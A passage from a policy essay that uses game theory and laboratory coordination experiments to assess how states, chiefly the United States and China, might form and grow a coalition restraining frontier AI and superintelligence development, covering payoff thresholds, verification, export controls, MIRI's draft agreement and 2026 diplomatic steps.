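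Larger departures need a separate check. Going from 7 to 1 lowers a player's payoff by 60. But if the advantage of a violation comes only from crossing some technical threshold, a small violation may be pointless while a large one gains far more than 60.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach the same kind of condition for two countries that can develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

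**(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.**

A is the value of arriving first and B the value of arriving second. x is the chance that a country arrives first if it keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates, and c is the harm to each country from the dangers that acceleration creates. The left side corresponds to g and the right side to the loss of 10.

Suppose arriving first is worth 100 more than arriving second, and x is 20 per cent. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth 30. If the danger does each country more than 30 in harm, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. If the harm is less than 30, both accelerate.

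Countries also profit from AI before anyone reaches AGI, and Abraham and colleagues include these profits in a many-round version of the game. Suppose the danger carries a loss of 50 and each round brings a 10 per cent chance of AGI. If each country has to commit to one pace, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if accelerating alone earns less than about 2.2 extra per round before AGI arrives. Modest commercial gains could therefore undo an agreement that fear of catastrophe would otherwise support.

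### The case that states would break ranks

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any AI arms control agreement would be unstable in a tight race, because breaking out of it would be easy and the reward enormous. He reasoned that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could leave them behind permanently.

Hunter Ash, another critic of such agreements, argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for them. A country can build nuclear weapons and hold them in reserve, so anyone who attacks it must expect retaliation. But a country that has refrained from building AGI has nothing to retaliate with if a rival secretly builds it and keeps it under control. Ash concluded that deterrence cannot work unless the probability of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent.

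*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post by a philosophy teacher, quotes both men and then calculates when building alone is worthwhile. If neither side builds, nothing changes. A side that builds alone either wins something worth W or loses control, which does harm equal to D. Building alone is worthwhile only if the probability of losing control is below W/(W + D). If D equals W, this threshold is 50 per cent, close to Ash's figure. It falls to 10 per cent if D is nine times W, and to 1 per cent if D is 99 times W.

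The harm from losing the race does not appear in this formula, because a rival who is not building cannot win. Much of what Aschenbrenner and Ash describe is fear of being left behind, which is a reason to doubt the other side but not a reason to build when it is holding back. Their argument for a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how attractive winning is compared with the danger.

These values are guesses, and the people who decide may not set them by the national interest. In a comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, one reader pointed out that a leader might hope for ASI to save them personally from ageing and death. Such a leader could put W far higher than national power alone would justify.

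### Does a bigger prize bring a bigger danger?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that two beliefs held by supporters of a race to ASI should make anyone who accepts both want to avoid it. These beliefs are that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first.

If ASI could defeat a nuclear power, that power would have good reason to attack the project building it before it succeeded. A system that powerful could also threaten the state that built it if control failed. Even if control held, the few people in charge could become too powerful for democratic institutions to restrain. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

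Other recent work supports the concern about war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that rivals might take extreme preventive action if American AI seemed threatening enough. They suggest the United States could make itself safer by showing it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues more broadly that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

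In the temptation calculation, g and the loss from dropping rise together. But this argument is weakest for a moderate advantage. A state might expect AI to greatly strengthen its economy and armed forces without making it so dominant that rivals would risk war to stop it. If its leaders also think they can control the system, they face a real temptation and only a modest danger. Katzke and Futerman's argument does not cover this case because they consider only races for a decisive advantage.

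### How risky is it to restrain alone?

In the models of Polborn and of Abraham and colleagues, a state that holds back while its rival races always does worse than if it had raced too, because it faces the same danger and is less likely to win. It therefore needs some confidence that its rival will hold back before it does so itself.

Katzke and Futerman offer an example in which that confidence can be very low. Going by their description, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating is then worthwhile if the other state is more than 11 per cent likely to cooperate. Because the gap between 10 and 1 is so wide, they think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

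Another example in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own ASI, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers a Chinese ASI as bad as losing control, so it builds. By this reasoning, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. The example leaves out the risk of war, which would make building less attractive, but it shows how much the decision depends on the harm from being left behind.

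The payoffs in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20 per cent and losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will too. If losing the race is five times as bad, the state has to be at least 71 per cent sure. Fear of losing can therefore stop states from reaching an agreement that both would want to keep, even though it does not turn the situation into a prisoner's dilemma.

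Roussel and colleagues model two states that each either race or pause, and calculate how the outcome changes with the danger and with one state's lead. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. In their model, a pause makes development safe without ending it, so the states still compete for the prize. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which capability matters a great deal. The numbers are the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

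| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50% (equal states)** | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | Above 8.9 |
| **88%** | Below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The situation resembles a minimum-effort game only when the states could end up either both racing or both pausing. If the states are equal, this holds across a wide range of beliefs about the danger. If they believe the danger is greater still, neither needs to trust the other. Each pauses even if the other races, because pausing preserves the chance that a safe project will win.

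The range narrows as one state pulls ahead, and under these assumptions it disappears once the leader's chance of winning reaches about 79 per cent. A state that far ahead has room to be careful, while its rival can catch up only by taking risks. None of the growth experiments included this imbalance.

### Which states have to restrain?

Most countries could not build a frontier system even if they wanted to. Katzke and Futerman expect an artificial superintelligence project to require leading AI laboratories, huge data centres and chip factories. They think the United States and its allies are best placed to succeed, and that China may be able to compete. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. They consider only two states because computing power and talent are so concentrated.

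Blomquist and colleagues likewise observe that cooperation on safety comes down to a few decision-makers, because some countries develop frontier AI while others mainly use it. They also raise the possibility that great powers form a "privileged group", able and willing to provide a public good whatever others do. This could work for safety standards or research, but it works less well for restraint, because a state that holds back cannot make up for another that builds.

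Pairs coordinate best in the laboratory, which favours restraint if only two states or blocs matter. But pairs may also be the most tempted to loosen their restraint, because a slight loosening is more likely to decide who wins when there are fewer rivals. In Polborn's example, the chance of catastrophe falls from 7 to 3 per cent as the number of rivals rises from two to ten, or from 42 to 21 per cent when a small lead is nearly decisive. Polborn assumes, however, that players settle on the safest available equilibrium, which large laboratory groups seldom do.

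A later model co-developed by Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), points in the opposite direction. Firms in the model divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources toward speed and raises the risk. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The effect of the number of firms on temptation therefore depends on the model, but its effect on strategic uncertainty has solid experimental support.

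A state also counts as a single player only if it can restrain every developer in its territory. One company that ignores the limits can lower the minimum for its country and everyone else. Roussel and colleagues add that leaders also compete in domestic politics, where the next election may matter more to them than a danger years away.

The number of states whose restraint matters could grow. Katzke and Futerman warn that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or found much more efficient algorithms. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, also lets others start from a finished system, so even a state that could never train a frontier model might be able to make an existing one more dangerous.

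How well states can observe each other matters as much as how many there are. Katzke and Futerman expect other states to notice an ASI project building the enormous data centres it would need. But states cannot tell from a satellite image whether the computers inside are training a new model or running an old one. Unlike players in the laboratory, they would have to estimate the group minimum and might mistake a compliant partner for a cheat.

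Inspections could reduce this uncertainty, but they could also expose secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite Coe and Vaynman's finding that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without endangering the inspected state. Katzke and Futerman think ASI could be an exception, since states could keep the largest training sites separate from the computers their armed forces use.

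### What leaders would have to believe

The experiments are relevant if leaders believe that a single failed project could harm everyone, that going ahead alone would add more danger than the lead is worth, and that holding back alone would leave them worse off. The comparison also requires that no state be so far ahead that the others see recklessness as their only hope.

All the states that could build such a system would have to share these beliefs. Suppose losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. A state that puts the probability of losing control at 20 per cent will hold back if it trusts the others to do the same, but one that puts it at 5 per cent will build even if it is certain that nobody else will. In the laboratory everyone had the same payoff table, so players might doubt what others would choose but not what payoffs they faced.

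Roussel and colleagues see signs that governments are taking the danger more seriously. In 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and several governments have since set up AI safety institutes. But signing a declaration does not require a state to give up any advantage. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Governments may well believe that AI is dangerous and still think the lead is worth the risk.

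Beliefs could change as dangers accumulate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the race to include growing risks from misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

If leaders think the advantage outweighs the danger, experiments on repeated social dilemmas are a better guide than minimum-effort experiments. Abraham and colleagues show that two countries can sustain restraint even then, provided that both do better under restraint than in a lasting race before AGI arrives, AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, and each can detect and respond to the other's acceleration. In Charness and Yang's voluntary groups, contributions likewise stayed high only while members could expel free-riders.

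Even where the payoffs match the minimum-effort game, timing can make the experiments a poor guide. A laboratory player whose high effort goes unmatched loses a little money and can adjust in the next round. A state that discovers too late that a rival has built ASI may have no chance to adjust, which is why Ash's point about retaliation matters here. The experiments are therefore most relevant to limits that take effect early enough for a state to respond if it sees a rival break them.

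## What does the evidence imply for growing an AI restraint coalition from a core club?

If restraint in frontier AI is close enough to a minimum-effort game for the experiments to apply, a coalition could copy Weber's successful groups by starting with a small core club and admitting other states one at a time. But a state outside the coalition can build a system that harms the members as much as itself, whereas Weber's waiting students could not affect the players' earnings. This difference changes which lessons from the experiments apply to a coalition.

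### Outsiders who count

Suppose twelve states could build a dangerous system and each has a 90 per cent chance of showing restraint, independently of the others. Two of them form a core club. Under the standard payoffs, restraint is worthwhile for a member only if there is a more than 50 per cent chance that every other state affecting its payoff will show restraint. If only its partner affects its payoff, that chance is 90 per cent. If all eleven other states do, the chance is 0.9¹¹, or about 31 per cent.

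Complete trust between the two members would help very little, since the chance that all ten outsiders restrain would still be only 35 per cent. The club has to bring outsiders in or change what they do. Suppose joining raises a state's chance of restraining from 90 to 98 per cent, perhaps because members inspect one another. The table shows the chance, from one member's point of view, that all the other relevant states restrain.

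| Members, out of 12 states | If outsiders do not count | If outsiders count |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 98% | 34% |
| **4** | 94% | 41% |
| **6** | 90% | 48% |
| **7** | 89% | 52% |
| **8** | 87% | 57% |
| **12** | 80% | 80% |

If outsiders do not count, every new member is one more state that might fail, so the chance of success falls as the club grows. If outsiders do count, each one is a risk from the start, and the chance of success rises as they join. In that case, restraint is worthwhile for members only once the club includes seven of the twelve states. Growing from two members to seven is hard because those states would have to join while restraint still looked likely to leave them worse off.

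A club can avoid this problem by delaying its limits until enough states have signed, as many treaties do. The confirmation step in Caparrós and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect, since players could withdraw if too few others had joined. States avoid the burden of restraint while they wait, but they also don't build a record of it.

Twelve is probably too many today. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a United Nations scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. If no other state can build a superintelligence, a club of these two has no outsiders who matter, and its members face the same problem as a pair in the laboratory.

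*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A US–China club would therefore have perhaps two years to bring in the next most capable states or hold them back.

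### Where to start

Weber started with pairs because pairs usually succeed. Among states, the easiest partners to recruit are often those with the least to give up. Two countries with no prospect of building a frontier system can promise not to build one and keep that promise for decades, but other states would learn very little from their record. Likewise, in the 1990 experiment, the success groups had while effort was free did not last once effort had a cost again. Restraint by the United States and China would be much better evidence, though it would also be much harder to get.

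Asking for less at first can make a difficult pair more likely to succeed. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, groups that raised their stakes gradually did far better than groups that began with high stakes. All four members of each group counted from the first round, so the experiment resembles states' situation more closely than Weber's does. The evidence therefore better supports gradually raising the level of restraint among the states that matter than gradually adding those states.

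Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, have drafted an international agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft sets out a path of this kind. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking the AI chips on its territory. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. After testing ways to check compliance, they would agree on binding limits, and other countries would join.

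Early steps can be too easy to show whether a state will take harder ones, though. A state may keep a promise not to attack power stations without being willing to give up a lead in AI. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, groups that succeeded at a low stake often failed when the stake suddenly jumped to a high one. Advance notice of training runs should be more informative than a promise about cyberattacks, because giving notice requires each side to reveal something its rival could use.

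### Admission

In the laboratory, admitting only a few people at a time keeps the group from facing several new risks at once. A capable state is already a risk while it is outside a restraint coalition, so delaying its entry protects nobody. The coalition should want such a state to accept limits as soon as it is willing, even if several others are joining at the same time.

Slow admission still makes sense for the powers that come with membership, such as a veto or access to secrets. Suppose a council must agree unanimously before it can respond to a new danger, and each member independently has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing. A council of two will agree about 90 per cent of the time, but a council of ten only about 60 per cent. In MIRI's draft, an Executive Council makes the main decisions by consensus. It begins with the United States and China and may never include anyone else. Other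 states can join the agreement without getting a veto, so the number of states under the limits can grow much faster than the number that can block a decision.

The same distinction applies to testing entrants. Salmon and Weber's quiz could keep out people who might have lowered the group's minimum, but a state that fails an entry test can still lower everyone's safety, and may do so more freely because it has made no promise. A coalition could instead apply its limits and inspections to new members from the first day, and withhold votes or shared technology until they have complied for some time.

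A state's intentions are also harder to test than a person's understanding. A quiz shows whether a person understands the game, but the main doubt about a state is what it intends. A government could register its known data centres, pass every inspection and keep a secret project somewhere else. A long period of compliance is reassuring only if inspectors would have had a good chance of finding such a project.

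### A record that others can trust

In McCarter and Sheremeta's experiment, records helped most when newcomers and existing members could see each other's. For a coalition, this means the founders would have to open their own facilities to inspection before asking newcomers to do the same.

Inspectors will sometimes be wrong. Suppose they check each of twelve members four times a year and wrongly suspect a breach in 2 per cent of checks. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 62 per cent. If members respond to the worst report, as players respond to the group minimum, they will often lower their effort because of a false alarm.

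A coalition can reduce this problem by reporting each member's record separately and settling doubts quickly. MIRI's draft gives a state five days to answer an inquiry, and members can ask for a short-notice inspection by neutral experts. The United States and China would also use their own intelligence services to check on each other, so neither would have to rely on the coalition's inspectors alone.

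A group's record can also harm it. Players in one of Weber's groups came to expect effort to fall each time someone joined. If a coalition weakened its limits to attract each new member, later candidates would expect the same, and existing members would expect the limits to keep falling. Exemptions for the first few entrants could therefore harm the coalition as it grows.

### After a lapse

Weber's managers did better after they had seen effort fall and slowed their groups' growth. After a breach, a coalition could likewise stop granting new votes or taking on harder commitments until inspectors confirm that the state responsible has corrected it. The coalition should keep applying its limits to new members during that time, because otherwise they would be free to build AI beyond those limits.

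Whether members should keep restraining their AI development after one of them lapses depends on how quickly that state could do serious damage. Yang and colleagues' seed groups could safely wait for a member to recover, but if a state breaks an AI agreement, the others may not get a second round. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan leaves AI chips in existence, so a state that openly abandoned the limits might be able to build a superintelligence quickly. If members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, they could have a decade or more to respond.

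Members of laboratory groups could seldom leave, but states usually insist on having that option. Under MIRI's draft, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others make sure it does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. A state that leaves in order to build it would have a strong reason to refuse to cooperate, so this protection depends on the coalition's ability to act against a former member.

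The results from Weber's managers also suggest that a coalition should grow when conditions are right rather than on a fixed timetable. MIRI's path has stages but no dates. A possible condition for moving to the next stage is a full year without an unresolved breach, but AI companies will not wait for the coalition to meet it.

### Slow growth and fast technology

A club of two states that admitted one more every six months would take five years to reach twelve. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN panel found that the capacity of AI agents to do software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate, capacity would double between 8 and 15 times in five years.

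Delay also makes limits harder to check. Scher and colleagues measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. They would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. But they cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a developer could match the capability of a banned run with fewer than 10²² operations, which would need no approval. This is one reason they also want to restrict research, even though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

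These trends come from a race in which American and Chinese companies do most of the development. If both countries stopped, progress elsewhere would probably be slower, and the coalition would have more time to grow. Slow growth is therefore much less risky after the leading states have accepted limits than before. A coalition that started with small countries and left the leaders until last would be growing most slowly while AI was advancing fastest.

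The opportunity to form a coalition may also come suddenly. Chatham House (2026), a London research institute, describes coordination as nearly impossible at present because the United States and China put national advantage before cooperation. It advises governments to prepare for an AI crisis and decide in advance how they would use its aftermath. The laboratory evidence gives this idea some support, since a visible change, such as a higher bonus, often helped failing groups recover. After a crisis, however, states might have to accept strict limits at once, without the earlier, smaller successes that helped Ye and colleagues' groups.

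### What could play the part of exclusion?

Partner choice worked in Riedl and colleagues' experiment because players could withhold a benefit from a low performer, whose choices then no longer affected them. States can withhold chips, AI models or market access from an outsider, but they are safe from it only if they stop it from building a dangerous system.

Chips come closest to offering both. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC's machines come only from the Dutch company ASML. A coalition that controlled this supply chain could make it much harder for an outsider to train a frontier system. In the example with twelve states and a core of two, suppose export controls stop half of the outsiders that would otherwise build. The chance of harm from each outsider falls from 10 to 5 per cent. The chance that neither the partner nor any outsider causes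 harm then rises from 31 to 54 per cent, which is just above the threshold, without any new members joining.

Smugglers can get around export controls, which also work badly against a state with its own chip industry and do not cover chips that outsiders already own. Scher and colleagues therefore want members to find existing chips and put any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Without China or the United States in the coalition, this plan could not cover most of the world's AI computing power.

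Withholding models is useful mainly because it lets a coalition reward members with safe access to powerful systems for medicine or industry. But a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. Riedl and colleagues compare exclusion to limits on travel from countries with weak health precautions, and note that a virus could still arrive through a third country. They think this unlikely if careful countries have contact only with one another. Travel limits would do little to stop a harmful AI system that can spread over the internet.

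Trade restrictions can hurt a large economy, but they also hurt the states that impose them. Caparrós and colleagues observe that sanctions often fail in international relations because the threat is not credible. An outsider that expects superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance might accept a few years of lost trade, while one that expects a modest benefit from continuing would be easier to persuade.

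The purpose of exclusion also matters. In the experiments, players could win their partners back by raising their effort. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, but mainly to keep its own lead. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a 2026 briefing on Chinese policy, reports that Beijing describes the controls as an attempt to maintain technological hegemony. If a state believes it will never get the chips whatever it does, the controls give it a strong reason to make its own chips and no reason to restrain its AI development.

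### Proposals and bodies in late 2026

MIRI's draft is the most detailed plan for a coalition built around the United States and China. Outsiders would face chip export controls first and then measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive alliance between former rivals who face an urgent common threat. Such an alliance needs its most powerful members at the start, unlike a club that relies on trust to grow, which would begin with the states that trust each other most.

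Another plan starts with middle powers, countries with some international influence but no realistic chance of winning the race. Their agreement would take effect once members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would then restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders, and would impose harsher penalties as research became more dangerous, up to full economic isolation. The plan's designers hope that each new member would make it costlier to stay out, until one superpower joined and put pressure on the other.

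Waiting for 20 per cent protects the first signatories from facing a superpower alone. But if the United States and China both stay outside, the group minimum depends on them whatever the members do. A critic of the plan says Washington could press members to leave one at a time. The plan's designers suggest heavy penalties for leaving as a possible answer. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) does not expect middle powers to match the United States or China in every part of the technology, and recommends that they build enough capacity and bargaining power to avoid subordination. ASML gives the Netherlands an obvious source of bargaining power, but in June 2026 the country joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths.

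In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, their presidents agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

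These steps resemble the early part of MIRI's path, but neither country has accepted a limit on how capable its systems may become. BigGo Finance adds that the presidents discussed superintelligence without defining it, and nobody can verify a limit on something the parties have not defined. The dispute over chips also continues (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

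Several larger bodies discuss AI without restricting its development. All 193 UN member states could take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will hold the last meeting of its current mandate in New York in May 2027. Also in July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, none of them is a major Western democracy, and the organisation focuses on infrastructure and skills for developing countries.

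A network of national AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as founding members, but not China. The institutes share methods for testing AI systems, and Tanner and colleagues note that the American one now has agreements with five leading developers to evaluate their models. They have some of the expertise that a coalition's inspectors would need, but no authority to stop a training run.

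| | States involved | How a state joins | Treatment of outsiders | Limits on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI's draft** | US and China first | Accepts limits and inspections | Export controls and sanctions, with force as a last resort | Yes, if adopted |
| **Middle-power plan** | Open to any state | Signs, with effect at 20% of world output and population | Trade restrictions, rising to isolation | Yes, if adopted |
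| **US–China talks** | 2 | No route for others | No common policy | No |
| **UN Global Dialogue** | 193 | Through UN membership | No UN member is left out | No |
| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | 29 founders | Open to all sovereign states | May join | No |
| **Pax Silica** | 24 signatories | Signs a non-binding declaration | Some take part as affiliates | No |
| **Safety institutes' network** | 10 founders, including the EU | Takes part through a public technical body | No penalties | No |

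No existing body is a restraint coalition. When Scher and colleagues republished their proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

### A committed few or everyone at once?

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that an agreement can demand more of its members if it begins with the few states most committed to cooperation and admits less willing ones later than if it includes everybody from the start. Earlier research had mostly asked why states want international agreements, while Downs and his co-authors asked how members should manage admission, including what standards to set and how quickly to let candidates in.

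The order in which states join can affect how strict the limit is. Suppose five states prefer limits of strictness 7, 6, 4, 3 and 2, and choose one common level by majority vote. If all five vote at the start, they settle on 4, the middle preference. If the three that want the strictest limits start alone, they settle on 6. They can then require newcomers to accept 6 and require four of the five votes to weaken it. Only three of the five would prefer a lower level, so the limit stays at 6 after everyone has joined.

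The two least willing states will join only if membership is worth more to them than the freedom they give up. Until then, their limits of 3 and 2 may determine how safe everyone is. Restraint by three states out of five may bring those three little safety, whereas the members of a trade agreement can profit from it for years while other countries stay out. A committed core therefore needs to offer something else, such as access to chips, or have some way to hold outsiders back.

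Broad membership has long had supporters. In *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992), the political scientist Miles Kahler describes how the United States after 1945 favoured agreements with low barriers to entry. It opposed bilateral deals, which policymakers thought gave powerful states too much leverage over weak ones and made conflict more likely. An Executive Council of two superpowers with authority over everyone's AI research is the kind of arrangement those policymakers wanted to avoid. Governments that had no part in writing the rules may also be less willing to let inspectors in.

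A coalition could answer part of this objection by consulting other states before the limits are final and by giving them a role in inspections. Including everyone in each decision would be much harder, because priorities differ. In the consultations before the UN dialogue, governments ranked building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) presents the dialogue as partly a response to the gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else. Many of these governments want more access to AI and would probably give up strict limits to get it.

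Signing a universal declaration does not by itself make a state more reliable, although the outsider calculation seems to favour broad membership because a capable state can do harm whether or not it has joined. If success depended on all 193 UN members and each had a 99 per cent chance of restraining, the chance that the other 192 would all do so would be about 15 per cent. A coalition can leave most states until later without much danger because they cannot build a frontier system, but leaving China or the United States until later would be dangerous.

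A stronger objection is that separate clubs may become rival camps. Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization already have different leaders, and in laboratory experiments, joining two established groups was one of the least successful ways to create a large one. This is a good reason not to begin with a club of like-minded democracies. A core that includes both the United States and China would avoid the split, but its founders would also have to want it to grow. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules for AI.

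On the evidence so far, the most promising core is the two states most able to build dangerous systems, the United States and China, starting with small commitments that each can check. They should apply limits to the next most capable states as soon as possible, but be much slower to share the power to change those limits. If the United States and China refuse to start, other countries can still develop inspection methods and agree among themselves what they would offer or withhold. This preparation would not raise the group's minimum effort, but if Washington or Beijing later changed its mind, it would take less time to put in place limits that both could verify.
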